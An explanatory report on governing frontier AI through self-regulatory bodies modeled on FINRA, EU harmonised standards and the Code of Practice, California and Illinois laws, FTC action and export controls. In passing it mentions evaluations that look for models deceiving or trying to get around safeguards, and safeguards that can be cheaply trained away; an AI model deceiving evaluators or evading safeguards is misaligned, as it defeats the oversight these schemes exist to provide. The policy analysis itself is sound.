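A testing body with money and computers can find out what a model can do, but those resources do not enable it to make a developer act on the result. In 2026 several AI companies and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, backed a self-regulatory organisation to make developers act. Such an organisation makes and enforces rules for the industry that runs or funds it, sometimes under government supervision.

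### What members can agree to

Developers can set up an industry self-regulator without a new statute, provided they stay within competition law. The membership contract could let it audit, fine and expel members, and publish its findings. Members could even promise not to release a model that fails the regulator's tests. But the contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a member that expects a dispute may be able to resign first.

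Suppose five developers sign such a contract, with a $50 million fine for releasing a model that has failed. One releases a failed model anyway, because the model earns $100 million a month. It refuses to pay the fine, and the others expel it. If a tenth of its customers insist on the body's certificate, the expelled developer loses $10 million a month, but it keeps the other $90 million and no longer has to pay for audits.

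The body could sue for the fine, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual payment meant to punish rather than compensate. The remaining members could warn the public. They could also ask cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but a joint boycott might break competition law.

If the law allowed only members to sell frontier models, expulsion would cost the developer the whole $100 million a month. The developer would probably pay the fine or fix the model long before it was expelled. A similar statute gives the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which these proposals are usually based, its power over American stockbrokers.

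### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation with more than 3,200 member firms, according to the Washington Examiner. Its power comes mainly from three parts of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended.

- Membership: section 15(b)(8) forbids most brokers to do business unless they belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA.
- Rules: under section 19(b), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most FINRA rules before they take effect. Section 19(c) lets the SEC change or delete them on its own initiative.
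- Sanctions: a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA and then to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel the penalty. After that it can go to a federal appeals court.

FINRA's fines depend on its power to exclude brokers from the industry. In 2000 its predecessor fined a brokerage and its owner $1 million and expelled the firm, but they didn't pay. FINRA sued, and in 2011 an appeals court ruled that Congress had not given it the power to collect fines through the courts. A broker that wants to stay in business still has to pay, because FINRA can suspend brokers that don't.

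Congress built this system slowly. A 1938 law authorised the first association and let brokers stay outside it, although members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. According to the Cato Institute, Congress widened the SEC's control in 1975, after gaps had emerged in the industry's own regulation. Membership became compulsory for nearly all brokers only in 1983.

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. However, Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has created similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Other agencies supervise the self-regulators in those fields, so an AI self-regulator would not have to report to the SEC.

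### How much power Congress can delegate

The US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided them, and the Court upheld it in 1940. A private body may therefore help the government regulate, but a public agency has to stay in charge.

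The SEC's control over FINRA's rules fits this principle fairly well. FINRA's power to punish is harder to reconcile with it, because a sanction can ruin a firm before any public official reviews it. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, for misusing customers' money. While Alpine appealed, FINRA started a faster proceeding to expel it for allegedly disobeying part of the panel's order. That proceeding could have closed the firm before the SEC reviewed the expulsion.

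In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had conducted its review. In this preliminary ruling, the court found that Alpine would probably win on that point but let FINRA continue the hearing. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

The courts have disagreed more sharply about horse racing. A 2020 law lets a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), write and enforce safety and anti-doping rules. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks.

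In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new arrangement for making rules but objected to the enforcement provisions, because the authority could investigate and punish people without enough control by the FTC. The Eighth Circuit disagreed two months later.

The Supreme Court set aside both rulings in June 2025 and told the two courts to reconsider. It had just upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps to run, on the ground that a federal agency keeps control of the decisions. Its order in the horse racing cases did not settle how far a private body may go in punishing people.

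A public supervisor should therefore probably make or review the most serious decisions about AI models before they take effect. Thomas proposes something close to this. The self-regulator would handle inspections and lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, while the supervisor would concentrate on major violations that call for a large fine or the suspension of a model. The supervisor would also need the power to issue a temporary order in an emergency, since a dangerous model could do harm during an appeal.

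Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that even this kind of supervision is not enough. Because FINRA enforces federal law, he says, the people who run it should be appointed under the Constitution's rules for federal officers. The foundation made the same argument in a court brief in the summer of 2026. If a court accepted it, an AI body modeled on FINRA would be unlawful too. But the *Alpine* ruling did not rest on this argument, and stockbrokers have had a regulator of this type for more than 80 years.

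Thomas wants a private board mainly because the president, who can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, could not remove its members. Morgan objects to this independence. The more independent the board is, the easier it is to argue that nobody accountable to voters controls it.

### What Hassabis proposed

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis published a plan for a new body that would work in stages and be voluntary at first. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives.

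1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. Its developer voluntarily shares the model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model's abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and looks for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
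4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.

Kahn reports the second stage as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". Under Hassabis's wording, a developer could comply by handing over its model two days before launch, which might not leave enough time to finish the long agent tests that governments care about most.

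Hassabis would let the body set the thresholds and update its tests, perhaps every three months at first. Thomas would give the supervisor control of the threshold, because established companies could otherwise set it to suit themselves. He would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, which only a handful reach, and later switch to a capability test.

Training compute is a poor measure of ability, and a benchmark gives a developer that wants to avoid regulation a reason to score badly. But Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label, which he called a "prestige kind of asset", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. They may want it only while the reviews are voluntary.

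### Where a statute becomes necessary

The first three stages of the plan can rely on developers' consent. The fourth requires a statute, because the body needs one as soon as it has to control a developer that has not agreed to its rules or has withdrawn its agreement.

| What the body wants to do | Legal basis it needs |
|---|---|
| Write tests and recommend safety practices | None beyond ordinary company law |
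| Test a model whose developer agrees | Contract |
| Publish a bad result | Contract, if the developer accepted publication in advance |
| Influence what the government buys | The government's purchasing powers, which affect only companies that want its business |
| Make a non-member submit its model | Statute |
| Keep a failed model off the market | Statute, with a public agency making or reviewing the decision |

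The executive branch could give a self-regulator some power without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and that federal agencies buy only from companies that meet the resulting standards. This might be enough to get a developer with large government contracts to comply, but one that sells only to consumers could ignore the standards.

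Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In July it was still unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. The SEC's authority over FINRA comes from securities law, so the agency would probably need new legislation to make AI companies submit their models.

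Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts Hassabis's plan with a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a federal agency, similar to the aviation regulator, that could block releases from its first day. Amodei's approach avoids the problem of the expelled developer, but the agency could not begin work until Congress acted. Several bipartisan bills would require audits or tests before release, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*.

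### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided not to wait for a statute. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times reported. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that they planned to develop the body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

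The companies had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The order could have given the standards body official recognition and perhaps a role in government purchasing, but it could not by itself have made membership compulsory.

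The self-regulator is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Certification may be the easiest to put into practice, since the companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors. An auditor that lost its certification would lose business, even without a law.

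Reports in late September did not specify the authority's enforcement powers, and the companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December. The authority's power will depend largely on the membership contract. If a company can leave at any time without losing anything, the authority will resemble the body that expelled the developer in the example. It could have more influence if members had to give long notice before leaving and could not stop it from publishing their results.

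### Speed and expertise

Industry money makes it easier to hire people who understand the newest models. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, the $10 million that Congress allowed NIST to spend on its AI institute in 2024 would have paid for ten engineers for a year, with nothing left for computers. Congress could let a government agency pay such salaries, but Thomas argues that in practice it never does.

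A self-regulator can also write rules quickly because its staff and members already know the technology. But members may have little reason to keep improving the rules once they have satisfied the statute. Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule by a fixed deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate. This threat might work because companies usually prefer to draft a rule themselves, but the voluntary authority has no supervisor to make it.

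Bessent's proposal also had a practical advantage for developers. The government had just restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch, with no settled procedure for either. Regular tests with published rules would at least let a company know what it had to do.

### Five questions for the new body

Nguyen and colleagues think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but list five problems it would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

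Independence is a problem even for FINRA, whose board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and a board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. Kahn reports that in the first year FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none, while SLCG, a consulting firm, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be quick to see misconduct, but a former FINRA enforcement chief has also said that FINRA's fines are too low.

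An AI self-regulator would have only a handful of members, which makes capture by the industry more likely. Thomas expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. But if there are only five developers, two can easily be lenient with each other, since each knows it will soon have a model under review. A board with an independent majority would help, provided the companies could not choose the independent members alone. Thomas would require each candidate to win majorities among both the independent and the industry members.

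An AI self-regulator would face national security questions that FINRA has never faced. A body with early access to every developer's best model would be an obvious target for spies, and its findings could be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for officials. Only the government can grant security clearances, so even a wholly private body would need the government's cooperation for some tests.

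A self-regulator's legitimacy depends partly on how it treats smaller companies. Axios notes that start-ups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than Google or OpenAI would. If certification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion in sales and 20% from one with $100 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups but not a small company that builds a frontier model.

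Other countries may not trust a body that American companies fund. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Kahn notes that many countries rely on American decisions about medicines, so strict American tests for AI might also become a worldwide standard. But drug companies want to sell in the United States, and a government that builds a model for its own army does not need American approval.

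Hassabis wants the rules to cover foreign models too, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Thomas would forbid American cloud companies to offer uncertified models, rather than regulate the foreign developers directly. He thinks this would stop most business use, though a determined person could still download one. The ban would also need a statute, because the cloud companies are not members of the body.

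Nguyen and colleagues want the agreement to include access to models that developers use only internally. They also suggest attracting talent with scholarships and stable careers, so that evaluators don't see the job as a step towards working for a developer. Thomas would also license the safety staff inside companies, who could lose their licence for signing off a bad evaluation.

The measurement problem becomes more serious when a test can keep a product off the market. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. For every 100 models, it will fail an average of 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the failures will be mistakes. In a voluntary review, the developer and the tester can look at a doubtful result together. A statute that bans every model that fails would need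 to provide for a quick appeal and a second test.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and admitting that early results are provisional. This is sensible, but it means the compulsory stage may not "quickly follow" as Hassabis hopes it will. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants independent audits and a clear timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. Without one, companies could keep the system voluntary by arguing that the tests are not ready.

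Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws a stricter lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026). He argues that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's history partly supports him, since Congress repeatedly had to strengthen the SEC's part in the system.

### Licensing several private regulators

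A government could also license several private regulators and let developers choose among them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. A developer that opts in would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it has wrongfully harmed) when customers misuse its models.

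Ball wants the regulators to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, because nobody yet knows which approach works best and a single regulator might choose a poor one. He would also regulate companies rather than individual models, since developers change their models almost weekly and any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date.

The proposal is voluntary but still needs a statute, because a contract cannot take away the right to sue from people who didn't sign it. The protection from liability also determines whether anyone joins. Suppose certification costs a developer $30 million a year and removes its liability for misuse claims. The developer will join if it expects those claims to cost $100 million, but not if it expects them to cost only $10 million because courts rarely hold developers responsible.

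People harmed by misuse would bear part of the cost of this bargain. If a criminal uses a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim may recover nothing from either the criminal or the developer. The bargain is worthwhile only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for the lost claims.

Competition also gives developers a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold complex securities paid the credit-rating agencies and could take their business to another agency if they disliked a rating. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the private regulators. But officials would need much of the same expertise as a regulator, and access to the same models, to tell that it was too lenient.

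## Laws that give voluntary standards legal effect

Ball's plan would reward certified developers with protection from lawsuits. Legislators can similarly let others write a standard and decide only what happens to companies that follow or ignore it. Courts and regulators can also give a standard legal weight without a new statute.

| Route | How it works | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the standard | A statute makes following a particular document a duty or a defence | Texas's defence for companies that use NIST's AI risk guidance |
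| Presumption of conformity | The authorities treat a company that follows the standard as complying with the law | Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act |
| The company's own framework | The company writes its rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them | California's SB 53 |
| Required audit | An outsider checks the company every year | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Public purchase | The government buys only from companies that meet the standard | California's planned vendor certifications |
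| Reasonable care | A court uses the standard to help judge whether a company was careless | California's SB 813 |
| Deception | A regulator punishes a company for breaking a public promise | The US Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation |

Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the latest version of NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. NIST wrote the profile as voluntary guidance, and Texas does not require companies to use it, but following it can help a company defend itself if the state sues.

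### Harmonised standards in the EU

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A standard gets legal effect in four steps.

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write it.
2. They draft and adopt the text.
3. The Commission checks that the text meets its request and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
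4. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers.

A finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes its reference. If the standards organisations refuse the Commission's request or produce an inadequate standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption.

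The presumption can save a company a lot of work. Under the Act, a company that makes a high-risk biometric system may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it has to pay a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a government, to assess the system.

The Act regulates frontier models separately from high-risk systems. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but the Commission's 2023 request for standards covered only high-risk systems. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues noted in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that no standards existed for the evaluations the Act required. The Act provides for a code of practice that providers can use until a harmonised standard is ready.

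### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

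The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. On evaluation, a signatory promises to:

- assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation
- use state-of-the-art methods, and draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could
- bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find any
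- send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

The Code also requires tests to have three qualities that Paskov and colleagues had proposed. A test has internal validity if its result reflects the model and not a flaw in the method, and external validity if the result is evidence of how the model behaves in real use. It is reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data and code. Paskov and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to show how external validity can fail. Meta had tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but not what it would do after someone had cheaply trained its safeguards away.

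These evaluation promises cover more than the Network's guidance, which leaves out loss of control and many other topics. But the Code mostly describes how good a test must be rather than which test to run. The phrase "state of the art" can cover new methods without an amendment, though a developer and the AI Office may disagree about what it currently requires.

Signing the Code changes a company's legal position in three ways. First, the company can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that hasn't signed must show other adequate means of complying. Second, the Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that it may send other companies more requests for information and access. Third, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

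Suppose the AI Office asks OpenAI and Meta how they test for cyber risks. OpenAI can send the report it wrote under the Code. Meta has to explain what it did and why that was good enough, perhaps by comparing its methods with the Code it rejected.

Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards and common specifications. The Commission could therefore decide that a signatory had followed the Code and still broken the Act, though this would be awkward because the Commission has formally judged the Code adequate. A signatory that breaks the Code but complies with the Act in some other way should not face a fine.

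These differences became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can also require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into line with the Act.

### California makes developers keep their own rules

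California's SB 53 makes a company's own policy enforceable. Since January 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company.

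Another of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The developer must describe its approach but does not have to adopt any particular standard. The law therefore gives developers a reason to consult standards, but it does not give those standards direct legal force.

Only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to follow its own framework. National Law Review adds that large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

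The main weakness is that the developer chooses what to promise. A developer that promises ten tests before each release and runs nine has broken its framework, while one that promises five and runs all five has complied despite testing less. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise both to promise less, which they can do if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. A developer could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply with this part of the law.

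The state also cannot easily tell whether a developer has kept its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Whistleblowers may be quite effective, because the staff who run the tests know which ones the company skipped, and SB 53 protects many of them from retaliation.

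California chose this approach in SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models, and critics said it created new liability for harm. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a more flexible framework that companies can fill in as best practice develops.

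*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53, defends this flexibility. Ziosi and colleagues argue that a law passed too early may lock in a bad policy, while one passed too late leaves people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for a better law. They still think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and check companies' claims, and must decide how detailed the frameworks should be. Some of the study's contributors, who know the system well, have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, which gives some of them a stake in it.

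Under Newsom's recommendations of 18 November, AI developers would largely stop setting their own rules. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to enact these proposals.

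### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has tried to fix the verification problem with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It applies to any such developer whose models people in Illinois can use. Tam says the audits check compliance and begin in 2028.

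A compliance audit could catch a developer that promised ten tests and ran nine, but a developer that promised only five could still pass. Anthropic has proposed a law with a more ambitious review, in which an independent evaluator would see the developer's full risk report, try its most capable models, and publish an opinion on whether the company had judged the danger correctly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the proposal.

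Many more models may need audits in Illinois within a few years. The state's law, like those of California and New York, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Mondaq's article on Illinois, only a handful now exceed that level, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is one-tenth as high.

California has regulated the auditors without requiring audits. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law after 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A registered auditor:

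- must use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist
- may not audit its own work, or assign someone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months
- must say whether the company followed its own safety rules within the scope of the audit
- must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access it received.

The last duty would help readers of a report like the one on Hugging Face, whose investigators had agreed not to examine some of OpenAI's conduct. If this law covered the audit, readers would at least find those limits in the report itself.

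The second law creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets such an organisation charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but its pay may not depend on the result. The state had until 2028 to decide who qualifies, but an order from Newsom moved the deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

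The July 2026 version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write two standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for companies that wanted to exceed it. Legislators removed the commission and its standards on 24 August, so California will judge auditors partly by standards that it does not write. The software trade group BSA welcomed the change but still thought the bill premature.

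### What a standard proves in court

A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and either side can use a standard as evidence. A developer may say that it did what the industry recommends, and a victim may say that the developer ignored precautions its competitors took.

A company can be held liable even if it followed industry practice. In 1928, two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners at the time did not supply radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer could similarly be held liable after following a standard that was plainly out of date.

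Legislators can change how much a standard counts. California considered three versions of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records.

1. Certification by an approved private body would have been an affirmative defence, so a certified developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage. The law firm Pillsbury notes an exception for intentional misconduct.
2. Certification would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A victim could still win by proving otherwise.
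3. Under the law as enacted, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The second version may have helped developers less than it seemed to, because the victim usually has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would mainly have forced the victim to produce evidence that the certificate was wrong or incomplete. The final version helps developers even less, since a court might well have considered an audit without being told to. According to Mondaq, an audit could count in the developer's favour, but the phrase's exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also count against the developer if the auditor had found a fault that the company never fixed.

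The enacted law also provides that nobody is liable solely for failing to meet a standard identified under it.

### Public buyers and broken promises

A government can require the companies that sell it AI to meet a standard without regulating other companies. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes an order of 30 March 2026 that gave two California departments 120 days to recommend certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. The law firm calls the order legally modest because it asks only for recommendations. Even a finished rule would have limited reach. The US federal government required its agencies to specify OSI networking protocols for five years, but most of the market still chose TCP/IP.

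General consumer law can give legal effect to a company's voluntary promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order.

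An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the FTC is investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts reports that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and that the agency is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of a White House task force considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. The investigation is not a finding that any company broke the law, but it will test how much a government can do about AI safety without an AI law.

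A deception case would be strongest if the developer had made a specific promise. Suppose a developer tells business customers that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without that testing. The customers could argue they paid for a safeguard they did not get. A statement that the company "takes safety seriously" would be much harder to disprove.

The FTC may also struggle to help people who never relied on the promise, such as patients of a hospital that an AI agent attacked. It could instead argue that the company's conduct was unfair, a claim that doesn't require a promise. It would then have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

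A company can reduce the risk of a deception case by promising less, because consumer law doesn't require it to publish a safety policy. SB 53 partly addresses this in California by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### Mythos, Fable and a borrowed power

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by requiring an export licence through an "is-informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department uses such a letter to notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The US government had no general statutory power to approve AI releases at the time.

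The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose the export controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The section the department cited covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and lets the department impose interim controls by telling a person that they need a licence. Congress wrote the Act to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals and military customers. It contains no test of whether a model is safe for the public.

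Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to an EIN Presswire press release, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The rule covered only foreigners, so a developer that could verify nationality might have kept a dangerous model on sale in the United States.

On 30 June the department wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the decision followed new safeguards.

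In effect, Anthropic had to improve its models' safeguards before it could sell them again, much as it might under a licensing law. But there was no published standard for how good the safeguards had to be. The government had not released the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it. The 2018 Act also exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review.

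The government borrowed an existing power, so it could act quickly in what it considered an emergency, when a new statute might have taken years. But other developers could not learn from the case what they had to do. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

### Whether the standard is still voluntary

A standard remains formally voluntary if a company may comply with the law in another way, but whether it is voluntary in practice depends on who has to prove what and how much the proof costs.

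Suppose a regulator examines 100 companies. The evidence shows that 40 comply and 20 do not, and is inconclusive for the other 40. If the regulator has to prove a breach, it can act against only 20 companies. If each company has to prove that it complies, the regulator can act against 60. A rule about the burden of proof can therefore change the outcome of many cases without changing what companies must do.

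A presumption helps companies most where they would otherwise bear the burden of proof, so it matters more under the AI Act, where providers have to demonstrate compliance, than it would have in a California negligence case.

Whether a developer has a real choice about following a voluntary standard also depends on what the alternative costs. Suppose following the standard costs $12 million a year, while the developer's own method costs $5 million plus $4 million to document for the regulator. If there is a 10% chance that the regulator rejects the method, and rejection would cost $60 million, the expected loss adds $6 million and brings the average cost to $15 million. The developer will then probably follow the standard. If the chance of rejection is only 2%, the average cost falls to $10.2 million, and using its own method becomes a realistic option.

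A regulator can keep a standard voluntary by publishing what it will accept as equivalent and employing people who can judge an unfamiliar method. The AI Office may find this difficult because its safety staff is small. An official with little time will find it easier to compare a company's documents with the Code than to decide whether a different approach works equally well.

The label "voluntary" can therefore mislead. Meta could refuse to sign the Code and keep selling its models in Europe, which it could not do if the Code were compulsory, but a small developer without Meta's lawyers might feel that it had to sign.

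### For and against legal reference

Supporters of referring to standards in law expect more companies to use them as a result, and there is some evidence for this. Mondaq reports that OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the California, New York and Illinois laws on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, weeks before the governor signed it. Many companies also signed the EU Code a year before the Commission could fine anyone. They knew the Commission would gain that power, so their signatures are weak evidence of what companies would do without a law.

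Companies also gain certainty, because a developer that knows one accepted way to comply can plan its tests and budget, even if it would have preferred another method. The benefit may be greatest for small companies that cannot afford to design and defend their own approach.

But the text may go out of date. When a US federal regulation incorporates a private standard, it must name a particular edition, and a later edition has no legal effect until the agency amends the rule. That would be a serious problem for a standard that named a benchmark as short-lived as ARC-AGI-3. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes this fast. They want a group of independent researchers inside the AI Act's institutions to keep evaluation standards current.

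Texas avoids the problem by referring to the latest version of NIST's profile, but this lets NIST change the effect of a Texas law without asking the legislature. The objection is stronger when a private body writes the standard. AB 1405 directs auditors to use widely recognised industry standards. If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI writes those standards, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will have helped write them for their own auditors to apply. The EU has more protection against this because the Commission checks a harmonised standard before giving it legal effect, and governments and the European Parliament can object to it.

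People may also have to pay to read the rules. ISO and many national standards bodies fund their work partly by selling documents, and a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. The expense is trivial for a frontier developer but might matter to a journalist or a victim who wants to check several standards. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing standards that form part of EU law, and that the Commission had therefore been wrong to refuse two campaign groups access to harmonised standards on toy safety. A US appeals court held in 2023 that a non-profit could post standards online for free once the law had incorporated them.

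The EU Code and NIST's guidance are already free because public money paid for much of the work. If legislators rely on private standards instead, they may have to pay the standards bodies for the sales they lose by making those standards free.
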